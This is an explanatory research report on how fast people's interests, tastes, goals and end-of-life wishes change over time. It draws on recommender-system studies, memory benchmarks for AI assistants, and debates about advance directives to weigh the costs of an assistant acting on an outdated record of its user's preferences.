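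Across 66 long-running studies, career interests became much more stable between ages 18 and 22, then stayed about that stable until around 40. The way people ranked their own interests was also more stable than how they compared with other people on each interest. This is encouraging for a career assistant, which mostly needs its user's own ranking.

*Vocational Interest Development in Adolescence* (Gfrörer, 2021) found a similar pattern in four German samples. Interest profiles were moderately stable from ages 11 to 14, but highly stable from 17 to 23 and from 22 to 34. Stability differed significantly between individuals at every age, and women's profiles were more stable than men's.

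Career interests can remain stable for longer than that. *Vocational interests across 20 years of adulthood* (Schultz, Connolly and colleagues, 2017) found that people's rankings relative to one another stayed very stable over two decades for every type of interest. On average, men became more interested in realistic work and less interested in investigative work, while women became more interested in enterprising work. Both lost some interest in artistic work. People who had lost a job changed more, but it is hard to tell from the study whether losing the job changed their interests or their interests had already begun to shift away from it.

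Average interests also shift earlier in life. According to an Illinois News Bureau report on a meta-analysis by Kevin Hoff and colleagues, girls' interest in realistic (hands-on, practical) activities begins to rise in late adolescence. An assistant that ruled out engineering for a 14-year-old girl because she disliked practical work might do so just before she started to enjoy that work.

### Comparing the rates

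The studies cover different lengths of time, so the last column below converts each correlation to a four-year equivalent, assuming a steady rate of change.

| Preference | Period studied | Correlation | Corrected for error? | Equivalent over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and habits (typical General Social Survey question) | 4 years, adults | about 0.80 | Yes, approximately | about 0.80 |
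| Life goals during college | 4 years, from 18 to 22 | 0.63 | Yes | 0.63 |
| Life goals after college | 18 years, from 22 to 40 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.88 |
| Career interests | 12 years, from 22 to 34 | high | – | – |

For comparison, the Dutch panel's estimate for basic values works out at 0.93 over four years. This fits the idea that broad priorities outlast specific ones, but the evidence is weaker than the order of the estimates suggests. The 0.80 for opinions is probably too low, for the reasons above. The 0.88 for adult life goals could be too high, because it assumes a steady rate of change, which would hide a faster drop in the first few years after college. The gap between the two may therefore not be real.

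The gap between 0.63 and 0.88 is harder to dismiss because the same people rated the same goals. For life goals, a target's accuracy after four years seems to depend heavily on whether the AI recorded it when the person was 18 or 22.

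## How fast do tastes change, and what do AI systems lose by not updating?

Researchers usually have to ask people about their goals and opinions, but companies record what people play, watch and buy every day, which gives evidence of their tastes. Studies of taste therefore have much larger samples and much shorter intervals between measurements than most surveys. Their results are also harder to interpret, because people often choose something different even though their tastes haven't changed.

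### Tastes over weeks and years

For *HorizonBench*, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how much they liked spicy food or crowds, on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again two weeks later.

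After 17.5% of the 470 experiences that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. That share is 45.7% if the threshold is two points and 6.6% if it is four.

Some of these rating changes must be noise. If careless answers alone gave each rating an independent 13% chance of moving by three points or more, about 18% of experiences would seem to have changed people's preferences even if nobody's tastes had changed. Li and colleagues left out delayed or cancelled plans, which would have made a useful comparison. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

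Studies of food cover much longer periods, but they mostly record what people eat rather than what they like. *Tracking of fruit, vegetables and unhealthy snacks consumption from childhood to adulthood* began with 1,950 Norwegian schoolchildren and surveyed them for 15 years. The tracking coefficient for fruit, which is similar to a correlation between earlier and later consumption, was 0.33. In *The tracking of dietary intakes of children and adolescents in Sweden*, 40% of the younger group and 49% of the older group had stable fruit consumption over six years. Much of that stability was due to chance, since the groups scored 0.10 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But children mostly eat what their parents buy, so their diets could change a great deal when they leave home even if their tastes stay the same.

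Some musical tastes last for decades. *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019) found that listeners particularly like music that came out when they were 10 to 20 years old. In *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), users of the streaming service Deezer who said they were interested in unfamiliar music explored more and had more varied preferences, but their preferences were about as stable over time as other users'. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that its record of a user's taste is stale just because they start playing artists they have never played before.

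Many recommender systems represent each user as an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises their behaviour. Researchers can measure change over shorter periods by comparing a user's embeddings from different dates. In *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025), the average similarity between a user's old and new embeddings was 0.82 after two weeks and 0.75 after four, where 1 means they point in the same direction. If the change had continued at its initial rate, the similarity after four weeks would have been about 0.67 (0.82 × 0.82), so the change seems to have slowed. However, the researchers produced each period's embeddings from a different set of data, so some of the change may come from the model rather than the users.

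### When choices change but tastes don't

Suppose Omar's streaming account plays jazz all autumn, carols in December and nursery rhymes in January. The carols are seasonal, and the nursery rhymes are for his daughter, who now uses his account. He has also stopped playing his favourite jazz album because he is bored with it. A fixed target that records Omar's love of jazz is still accurate, but a system that predicts he will repeat his autumn choices will do badly.

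*Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* tested whether moving home changes musical taste in the long term. It matched pairs of listeners by where they were during three holiday periods, because comparing the same time of year removes most of the effect of season. It then divided the changes by the normal variation among people who had not moved, because ordinary variation in what people play could otherwise look like an effect of moving.

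Changes in routine can have a similar effect to changes in season. *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration* (2023) used 596 million Deezer streams to build taste profiles and study how listening changes when people travel or their routines are disrupted. Someone who tries local music on a trip might return to their usual music at home, so a few weeks of data could not show whether their taste had changed.

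New releases are a bigger problem. In the study of people who moved, 28% of all streams were of songs less than a year old. A list of someone's favourite songs would therefore soon miss much of what they play, even if they still liked the same kind of music. *SCaLRec* (2026) separated the effect of an old user profile from the effect of old options, using data from Foursquare, an app that records visits to places. When the recommender had an old profile but current options, accuracy fell as the profile aged. When the options were old too, accuracy fell faster. An out-of-date profile therefore does some harm by itself, but a test that lets both age will overstate that harm.

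Boredom is harder to rule out. If Omar stops playing one jazz album but plays others like it, he is probably just tired of that album. If he plays no jazz for a year, a change of taste becomes more likely. On a shared account, a child's nursery rhymes are easy to spot, but the listening of a partner with taste similar to Omar's would be much harder to detect.

### How recommenders represent changing tastes

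Yehuda Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009) was an influential early attempt to deal with these problems. Koren worked with about 100 million film ratings from Netflix. His model allowed for films becoming more or less popular, and for each user's typical rating to change in two ways:

typical rating on day t = long-run average + gradual drift + that day's departure

The last term keeps one unusual day from changing the model's estimate of the user's lasting taste. The model also lets a user's interest in different kinds of film drift over time. Koren pointed out that a change in someone's typical rating might only mean that they had become a harsher judge, or that someone else in the household was now rating the films.

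Newer systems often combine a long-term summary of the user with their most recent behaviour. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) describes a system for choosing ads at the search company Yandex. One model summarises up to 8,192 past events, such as searches and clicks. A smaller model reads the latest 100 events each time there is a chance to show the person an ad. The system updates the long-term summary whenever the person clicks an ad, and once a week for less active users.

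The long-term summary can also be an average of everything the person has chosen. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) considers one version that weights all choices equally and another that gives recent choices more weight. Suppose someone listens to jazz for 12 months and then to folk for one month, playing the same number of songs each month. With equal weights, folk makes up 8% of their profile. If the weight halves with each month of age, folk makes up 50%. The second profile adapts much faster if the person's taste has changed, but it greatly overstates their interest in folk if they were only playing it on holiday.

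Old behaviour is very useful for prediction. In *Temporal User Profiling with LLMs* (2025), a profile of people's long-term film preferences predicted their choices better than a short-term profile did. In the Yandex study, a model that used only the latest 200 events improved on the existing system by 7.0 points on the researchers' measure of prediction error. Adding the long-term summary raised the improvement to 12.3 points. Koren found that giving old film ratings less weight made predictions worse. These results suggest that much of a person's taste lasts, although a long history would also help by averaging out noise.

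### What happens when a model stops updating

*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) reports the longest recent test, which used music and podcast listening from 2015 to 2025 by a sample of about 10,000 people. The researchers trained a recommender on data from before January 2022, stopped updating it, and measured how well it predicted what people played next. The model scored higher when the item a person played next was nearer the top of its first 50 suggestions.

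| Time since the last update | Share of original accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 97% |
| 1 month | 92% |
| 1 year | 88% |
| 3 years | 69% |

Lasting changes in taste probably don't explain most of the early loss. If accuracy had fallen at a steady 12% a year, it would have dropped only about 1% in the first month, but it dropped 8%. The training data ended on New Year's Day, so the end of the Christmas holidays might account for some of the difference.

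The later losses are also hard to explain by changes in taste alone. Accuracy fell by only about 4% between the first month and the end of the first year, then by about 12% a year. But in studies of values and personality, change usually slows over longer intervals. The faster decline more likely came from the growing number of songs the model wasn't trained on.

However, the model still had each person's recent listening as input when it made a prediction. Only what it had learned about how listening patterns relate to later choices was out of date. An AI given only a description of someone's taste in 2021 would not have had that recent data, and might have done worse.

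Fairly small updates recovered most of the lost accuracy. The researchers updated the model every six months with a carefully chosen 20% of the new data. After one year, the model had regained 72% of the accuracy that full retraining would have restored, and after three years it had regained 78%. Updates with a random 20% regained only 38% and 42%.

The Yandex researchers tested an old summary of the user separately from an old model. A summary that was five days out of date reduced the system's improvement by 0.38 points, while a model that was six months old reduced it by 3.40. They concluded that retraining the model matters much more than refreshing the summaries. But per day of delay, the old summary reduced the improvement by about 0.08 points and the old model by only 0.02. A six-month-old summary would be the closest equivalent to a fixed target, but the researchers didn't test summaries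 more than five days out of date.

A model of one person's moral choices can also become less accurate within days. Keswani and colleagues trained models on individual participants' decisions about kidney patients from one session and tested them on decisions from later sessions. In three of four tests, the error rate for the people whose choices were least consistent rose with the number of questions since training. The increase was smaller for everyone else. Again, the cause could be fatigue rather than drift.

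### Can assistants keep up with their users?

A language-model assistant can store everything its user has told it, but it must also work out which parts are still true. Most tests of this ability use simulated people, because researchers then know exactly when each preference changed.

Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, introduced a test, PersonaMem. They used the language model GPT-4o to write life histories for 20 fictional people, including their preferences, the events that changed those preferences and the reasons for the changes. GPT-4o then turned these histories into as many as 60 conversations with a chatbot. In one example, a user who likes pizza learns that they are allergic to gluten and later asks for food recommendations. The model being tested reads the conversations and chooses the best of four replies. The wrong replies rely on outdated or irrelevant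 information.

Leading models from early 2025, such as GPT-4.5, scored about 50%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Models were better at remembering a change than at acting on it. Averaged over 15 models, accuracy was 72% on questions about why a preference had changed and 62% on how it had developed, but only 43% on recommending something that suited the latest preference. Chao and colleagues found the same weakness in the 400 scenarios of *STALE*, where models that recognised a memory was out of date did not always use the new information. Models were also easily misled when the user's question assumed the old information was still true.

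Later tests are larger and make the changes harder to spot. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) has more than 1,000 fictional users and about 26,000 preferences, many of which the users reveal only indirectly. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes another benchmark, Memora, in which users revise and contradict what they said weeks or months earlier. The company reports that keeping an up-to-date picture of the user was much harder than recalling information, which was one of the easier tasks.

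In *HorizonBench*, simulated users mention the event that changed a preference but not the new preference. One user likes to explore ideas through Socratic discussion, but wants direct advice after she becomes a chief executive. The model must choose from five replies, one of which suits her old preference. Among the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

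These scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without seeing the conversations. The models averaged 27.9% on stable preferences and 25.1% on changed ones, so most of the difficulty has little to do with change.

A smaller test of two newer models shows more clearly where they go wrong. It used 200 questions about preferences that had changed:

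| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing thousands of irrelevant messages helped neither model, but one sentence from the user about their new preference helped both. The models had trouble inferring how the event had changed what the user wanted. Searching the history for messages similar to the question didn't solve this for the older models, since someone who talks about a new job may never mention how they like to receive advice.

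Some of these inferences are debatable. A new chief executive could easily still enjoy Socratic discussion. Three people who knew a user's old preference read what the user had said about an event. The majority chose the official answer on 87% of 60 questions, but all three chose it on only 42 (70%). On those 42, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra scored 33%. When the evidence is less clear, an assistant might do better to ask the user than to guess.

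### Giving old preferences less weight

Developers can also reduce the influence of old preferences during training. A common method, direct preference optimization, trains a language model on pairs of answers and a label showing which one a person preferred. It normally gives a label from last year as much weight as one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, changed this by multiplying each label's contribution by a weight that falls with age:

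weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

T is the present, t is the time of the label, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the newest labels have a weight of 1, labels 14 steps older count about half as much, and labels 50 steps older count about 8% as much.

In one experiment, the labels gradually switched from favouring helpful answers to favouring safe ones. The new method was over 10 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training at predicting the latest preferences. When preferences did not change, it did about as well as ordinary training.

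This seems to conflict with Koren's finding that discounting old film ratings made predictions worse. But discounting reduces the harm from outdated labels while making less use of old labels that are still true, so it should help most when preferences change a lot, as they did in Son and colleagues' simulations. In some tests, Son and colleagues also set γ using the known date of the change, which a developer would rarely know for real people.

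Discounting everyone's old preferences equally is especially wasteful if only some people have changed. *PEARL* (2026) proposes a method that forgets old preferences selectively. In one of its tests, 75% of simulated users gradually reverse their preferences over three rounds of training, so that what they liked most becomes what they like least. The paper leaves out preferences that drift at a constant rate, on the grounds that real ones settle after a period of change. Surveys of adults also suggest that change slows, but complete reversals are very rare in them. The method's success with reversals might not carry over to people whose priorities shift slightly over many years.

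### Clicks and simulated users as evidence

A click shows what someone chose from the options a system gave them. It can be a poor guide to what they want, particularly if the system influenced the choice. If Alice keeps ordering fast food, her order history will suggest that she likes it but won't show that she asked her assistant to help her stop. A recommender can also seem accurate because people play whatever it recommends.

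The listening data from 2015 to 2025 include whether someone searched for a song and whether they skipped it, so researchers could give more weight to songs that people looked for themselves. Companies also measure more than clicks. *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new ad system increased clicks by 2.96% and the value of what advertisers gained from customers' actions by 4.65%. The company mainly uses the second measure to decide whether to adopt a change, but that measure doesn't show whether buyers were later glad of their purchases.

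Complaints are more direct evidence of what people don't want. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a filter for Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles. The filter removes items that newer ones have replaced or that have lost their relevance with age, and it reduced users' reports of stale content by 54.9%. It tracks changes in the articles rather than in users' tastes.

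A simulated user's preferences are known, but the designers decide how often they change. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), 20 of 112 preferences (about 18%) change over four simulated months. In *HorizonBench*, 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real people's preferences change. Although Li and colleagues used their survey of 160 people to set the chance that an event changes a simulated user's preferences, the survey result includes an unknown amount of noise.

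*AlpsBench* (2026) instead uses real conversations, with human-checked labels for whether each new piece of information should add to an assistant's memory, change it or leave it as it is. This is closer to what an assistant has to do, although people don't always mention that their tastes have changed. Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for the reasons behind their choices.

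## What happens when wishes recorded in advance are applied later?

Doctors acted on people's old preferences long before AI systems did. An advance directive is a document in which someone states what medical treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. They might refuse a ventilator, for example, or ask for every available treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, doctors must defer to patients who have the mental capacity to decide. A directive therefore matters only once a patient has lost that capacity.

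An advance directive is the closest existing practice to a fixed target, but people can rewrite it for as long as they can make decisions. It only becomes fixed when nobody can ask them what they want any more. Researchers therefore study people who can still make decisions, asking them what they would want and then asking again months or years later.

### How many people keep the same wishes?

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with enough data to calculate how many preferences had lasted. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Decisions to refuse treatment were generally more stable than decisions to accept it. Hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients were more consistent than older adults without a serious illness. People who had already planned their care were also more consistent. The studies differed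 too much in their methods and intervals to give a meaningful average.

A newer and less reassuring review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their wishes.

The two reviews disagree partly because they counted differently. Murali and colleagues counted a patient's wishes as unstable if they changed at least once, and some studies asked as many as seven times. Among the 15 best studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. The length of the study made no clear difference. One study that asked only twice, over six years, found that fewer than a quarter of patients had changed their goals.

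Survey noise alone could produce this pattern. Suppose nobody's wishes change, but each time people answer a yes-or-no question, they have a 10% chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer. Then 18% of people will be inconsistent if asked twice, and 52% if asked seven times (1 − 0.9⁷ − 0.1⁷). If wishes really drift, longer studies should also find more inconsistency, although 15 studies are too few to rule out such an effect.

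The wording of the question also affects the result. In *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021) used a large American survey to see whether older adults had asked in a living will (a type of advance directive) to limit their treatment. Between 2012 and 2018, only 700 of 5,646 people (12%) changed their answer. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 85 people in Granada, Spain, said whether they would want treatment in six imaginary illnesses. After 18 months, 86% had not changed their preferences.

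Harder questions produced much less agreement. NEJM Clinician describes a Yale study of 189 people aged 60 or over with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. At least every four months, interviewers asked whether they would accept very burdensome treatment to avoid death, and whether they would risk physical or cognitive disability. According to I.M. Matters (2012), nearly half gave inconsistent answers over two years. People whose health got worse changed their answers more often, but some whose health was stable also changed theirs. People with an advance directive were no more consistent than those without.

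Broad goals may last longer than decisions about particular treatments, but the evidence is limited. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six goals up to three times over 24 weeks. Ratings were stable for 61% of people on extending life, 86% on being comfortable, and at least 80% on each of the other four goals. However, most people rated comfort as important every time, which left less room for change. Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between goals and treatment preferences.

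Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found that over half of the preferences measured in this research were about particular treatments. They also found little research on people over 80, who are especially likely to need a directive.

### Do people remember what they wanted?

The highest stability figures come from a study that asked people whether their views had changed. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, followed 5,726 Dutch people with advance directives for six years. Every 18 months, participants who had been through a major event, such as an illness or a death in the family, reported whether it had changed their views about the end of life. About 97 to 98% said their views had stayed the same or become stronger.

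The participants were unusually committed. Only about 7% of the Dutch population had a directive, and the researchers recruited members of a right-to-die association and a Christian patients' association. The participants' actions also suggest that they underreported change. Among the right-to-die members who had been through such an event, at most 1.6% said in any survey that their views had changed, yet 6 to 10% had altered their directive or written a new one. Some may have only wanted to make the same wishes clearer.

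Memory could explain some of the gap. In a 2008 study of false memories about end-of-life decisions, Stefanie Sharman and colleagues asked older adults which treatments they would want. About a year later, they asked again, and also asked what each person had chosen the first time. People whose choices had changed usually remembered their first choice as being the same as their new one. Relatives and friends who might have to decide for them made the same mistake.

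An assistant that asks its user "Is this still what you want?" could therefore get a sincere yes from someone who has changed their mind. A better check would be to ask the original question again without showing the old answer, then ask about any difference between the two answers.

### How illness changes what people find acceptable

AHRQ's *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study that Lisa Lockhart, Peter Ditto and colleagues published in 2001. The researchers asked 50 older people whether they would want to live or die in seven conditions, including a coma, constant severe pain and being unable to communicate. They asked again five to 16 months later. In four of the five most severe conditions, a quarter to a third of those who had first rated the condition as worse than death now rated it as better than death.

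Noise probably explains some of these reversals, since people who first gave an extreme answer had more room to move back towards the middle. But judgments also changed more when the interviews were further apart, which suggests that some of the change was real. With only 50 participants, the exact percentages are uncertain.

The researchers suggested updating directives when patients enter hospital. An update then could record either a lasting change or a temporary one. In a larger project, 401 people over 65 gave their treatment preferences once a year, and 88 who had spent more than two days in hospital gave them again about two weeks after going home. Those 88 wanted life-sustaining treatment less than they had before their stay. By the next annual interview, several months later, their preferences had nearly returned to their earlier level. A directive updated soon after the hospital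 stay might have described their lasting wishes less accurately than the old one.

Illness can also make people more willing to live with disability. The Hospitalist describes a study in which patients became more likely to find mild or severe disability acceptable with each month they took part. People with living wills were more likely to prefer death to disability, but their preferences could change too. This is a serious problem for directives, because many people write them before they have experienced the condition they want to avoid.

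Pain can have the opposite effect. Lou and colleagues found that people whose pain had worsened had almost four times the odds of adding limits on treatment to their living will, and were less likely to remove existing limits. In the studies reviewed by Murali and colleagues, patients who felt hopeless tended to move towards goals based on quality of life, while patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment.

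Nine of the studies in the 2014 review covered changes in health, but Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between those changes and changes in preferences. When a user becomes seriously ill, an assistant therefore has good reason to ask what they want, because it can't reliably infer this from the illness.

### Dworkin and Dresser on the authority of a directive

A patient's present wishes may conflict with her directive when she can no longer understand the decision. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems happy. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that, before she became ill, Margo signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing dementia. If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors give her antibiotics?

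Dworkin bases his answer on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in enjoyable experiences, such as a good meal or a favourite song. Critical interests concern what a person believes makes their life good as a whole, such as being close to their children or staying independent. Dworkin thinks critical interests usually matter more, and that a person's life can go worse by this standard even if they no longer notice.

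Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer judge her life as a whole, so Dworkin treats her last considered judgment as the authority on her critical interests. He concludes that respect for her autonomy and concern for her best interests both favour following the directive. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he accepts that withholding antibiotics may seem cruel, but thinks ignoring her wishes would be crueller.

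The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagrees, arguing that Margo's doctors should protect the interests Margo has now, and that many people do not see their lives as a single story whose ending they need to control. In *Advance Care Planning*, a set of slides on dementia directives, Dresser gives three reasons to limit the directives' authority: people face barriers to making an informed choice, they are bad at predicting what life with dementia would be like, and following their instructions could harm the patient. She also raises the possibility that directives discriminate against the later self.

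This dispute is partly about facts. The evidence that people become more willing to live with disability supports Dresser's concern about prediction. However, the people in those studies could still answer questions, and many people with advanced dementia cannot. Better predictions would not settle the moral question, because someone might know that she would be happy with dementia and still not want her life to end that way. Dworkin would respect that judgment, while Dresser would give priority to the happy patient.

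Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, defends a position between the two. He thinks doctors should generally follow directives, but that if a directive is vague, the person deciding for the patient may make a fresh judgment about the patient's life as a whole. That judgment can take into account what the patient is like now.

### How Dutch doctors decide

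Dutch law allows a doctor to perform euthanasia on a patient who has lost the capacity to ask for it, based on an earlier written request. The doctor must still be satisfied that the patient is suffering unbearably. Such cases are rare in advanced dementia, with two to 11 a year since 2015.

*Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (Coers, Ronde and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with doctors, other professionals and relatives about 14 requests, half of which ended in euthanasia. Doctors weighed the patient's advance directive against their present behaviour and visible suffering. Participants thought euthanasia was unjustifiable if doctors could not reconcile them. Of the seven patients who died by euthanasia, only two had completely lost the capacity to decide.

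In one case, a doctor took a man's ability to dance as a sign that his quality of life was still acceptable, while his wife described falls, incontinence and nights of anguished shouting. Giving priority to patients as they are now therefore still requires someone to judge how they feel. Another doctor recalled people who had dreaded moving into a nursing home but flourished after a few months. Dresser worries about this kind of mistaken prediction.

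### A promise to an earlier self

The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a different conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the later self can still think clearly. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will automatically give the land away and that only his wife can cancel. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it.

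The young man says that his ideals are essential to who he is, and that if he loses them, his wife should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to cancel the document. Usually, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. But his wife might feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the man now asking cannot release her from it.

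Parfit's example shows why someone could feel loyal to a person's earlier self, but it does not establish that she should refuse. If the older man is different enough to lack authority over the promise, the younger man may have had no right to give away the older man's property. Similarly, if dementia has made Margo a different person, her directive looks more like a decision about someone else's life than about her own.

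The argument for holding the nobleman to his earlier ideals depends on his having foreseen the change and asked his wife to resist it. An assistant with a fixed target is in a similar position to the wife, except that the user may never have asked it to ignore later changes. Most people who state a preference are describing what they want now.

### Giving each self some weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people take account of what they valued in the past, what they value now and what they will value later. They should give each self a weight and choose the option with the highest weighted total:

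value of an option = Σ (weight of each self × value of the option to that self)

Suppose the nobleman's younger self rates giving away the land at 10 and keeping it at 0, while his present and future selves both rate giving it away at 0 and keeping it at 6. If his younger self gets weight w and the other two share the remaining 1 − w, giving the land away scores 10w and keeping it scores 6(1 − w). He should give it away if w is more than 0.375.

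This makes it possible to respect an earlier self without giving it complete control. But the answer depends on the weights, and Pettigrew doesn't think everyone must use the same ones. It also depends on whether a 10 from the younger man means the same as a 10 from the older one. If the younger self tended to exaggerate, the calculation would give his wishes too much influence.

These positions lead to different answers when someone changes their mind after careful thought, gives in to a temptation or loses the capacity to decide. The nobleman would be changing his mind after careful thought if, say, he spent years studying farming and concluded that his plan would hurt the peasants. Alice may be giving in to temptation if her request for fast food comes from a craving she foresaw. Margo has lost the capacity to decide. Dworkin and Dresser wrote mainly about patients like her, so applying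 their views to the other two cases takes some interpretation.

| Position | Considered change of mind | Passing temptation | Loss of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Follow the new view | The earlier plan fits her deeper interests, but she is free to break it | Follow the directive |
| Dresser | Follow the new view | Consider her present interests, including her health | Protect the patient's present interests |
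| The nobleman's promise | Keep the original plan | Keep the original plan | Keep the directive, if the earlier self can bind the later one |
| Pettigrew | Usually follow the new view, unless the past self has a large weight | Usually keep the plan, if most of her selves support it | Depends on the weights |

A fixed target does worst when someone has carefully changed their mind. Only the promise made to the nobleman clearly supports keeping the old plan. His wife promised to refuse any request to cancel the document, so her promise applies whether he now has better reasons or his ideals have faded.

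The case for a fixed target is much stronger when it protects someone from a temptation they foresaw. But Alice would need to say in advance which requests the AI should refuse and how she could change the rule later. One option is a waiting period, since a craving would be a less likely explanation if she still wanted to drop the rule after a week.

### Can a model predict what a patient would want?

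Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often don't cover the situation that arises. Suppose someone with lung cancer has refused a ventilator in advance, then has sudden heart failure that a few days on a ventilator could reverse. They may still not want a ventilator if they are dying of the cancer, but want one now. Someone else then has to guess what the patient wants, and relatives often guess wrong.

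In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed a proposal to predict a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age and gender. Critics objected that respect for a patient requires evidence about that patient's own values. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a personalised version called P4. Developers would further train a general language model on the person's own emails, blog posts, medical records or answers to questions about treatment.

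The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how certain they would be, and how much they would want their family involved. For example, it might find that a patient once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live without being able to communicate. Relatives and doctors could then consider whether that remark applied to her present condition. Earp and colleagues recommend using the model alongside human judgment and, where possible, with the patient's permission.

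The proposal attracted many replies. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer all the published criticisms they could find. Some critics doubted that language models were accurate enough or feared that a model would default to the majority view in its original training data. Others pointed out that people present a selective picture of themselves on social media. The bioethicist Heidi Mertes argued that asking people to write a directive would be simpler.

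Two of the critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, later helped build a related system using a different kind of machine learning. It was up to 70.6% accurate, which they described as equal to or better than typical estimates for human decision-makers. This is encouraging, but the test is limited because nobody can ask an incapacitated patient for the right answer. Researchers instead compare predictions with what people say about imaginary situations while they can still decide. If people's answers change between interviews, even a perfect model of their lasting wishes would seem to make mistakes.

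Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers gave language models interviews with 1,052 people and had the models predict those people's survey answers. The models matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Since people don't always repeat their answers, the models were right less than 85% of the time. The surveys covered general attitudes, not decisions about medical treatment.

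### When the model is out of date

One critic, Jeffrey Bishop, argued that a model built from fixed data could not account for experiences that transform a person, such as a spiritual insight or the love of their family. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also rely on old memories, and that a model could include writing from the patient's last few weeks. A directive may be many years old. Earp and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that people should be able to exclude old material, such as social media posts from more than ten years ago that no longer reflect their values.

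Recent data would help, but it could easily be a small part of the total. If someone wrote the same number of emails each year for 20 years and was seriously ill throughout the last one, only 5% of the emails would date from the illness. Earp and colleagues note that developers can give some material more influence by training the model on it more times. If they trained it on the last year's emails ten times and on the others once, the last year's emails would make up about a third of the training data, counting repeats.

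But it is hard to know how much extra weight to give the emails from that year. They might show a considered change in what the person wants, or a temporary low like the one people had after leaving hospital. A model that gave them too much weight would repeat the mistake of updating a directive at the wrong time.

Even current data would not settle the dispute over Margo. Earp and colleagues want the model to reflect the deeper values a patient held when they could last decide for themselves, so her later happiness would not make its prediction wrong by their standard. This is closer to Dworkin's approach than to Dresser's. Someone who agreed with Dresser would want to know how Margo feels today, which her old emails cannot show.

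A model could be more useful while the person can still correct it. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested using P4 to draft an advance directive that the person could check and edit. If the draft relied on outdated writing, the person could notice before anyone acted on it. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* similarly favours digital tools that help people make their own choices.

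## When do preferences change faster than average?

Average rates of drift combine years of little change with years of rapid change. Someone whose values shift by 0.2 standard deviations in a decade might have changed slightly every year, or hardly at all until they emigrated in year eight. An AI target fixed at the start would lose accuracy gradually in the first case and suddenly in the second.

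One of the four studies in a 2009 paper by Bardi, Lee and colleagues tested whether people's values change more when their lives are more eventful. They surveyed 135 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and scored the life events each person had in between, from 20 points for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. This score had a correlation of 0.25 with the total amount a person's values changed, so events accounted for about 6% of the differences in how much people changed. The true share is probably higher, because survey noise also moves people's scores and weakens the correlation. Age had a weaker correlation with change (−0.15), with older people changing slightly less.

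Tradition was the only value that clearly changed more in people with more eventful lives, and it showed no overall tendency to rise or fall. Bardi and colleagues suggest that a shock makes some people more devout and leads others to give up their faith.

### Did the event change them?

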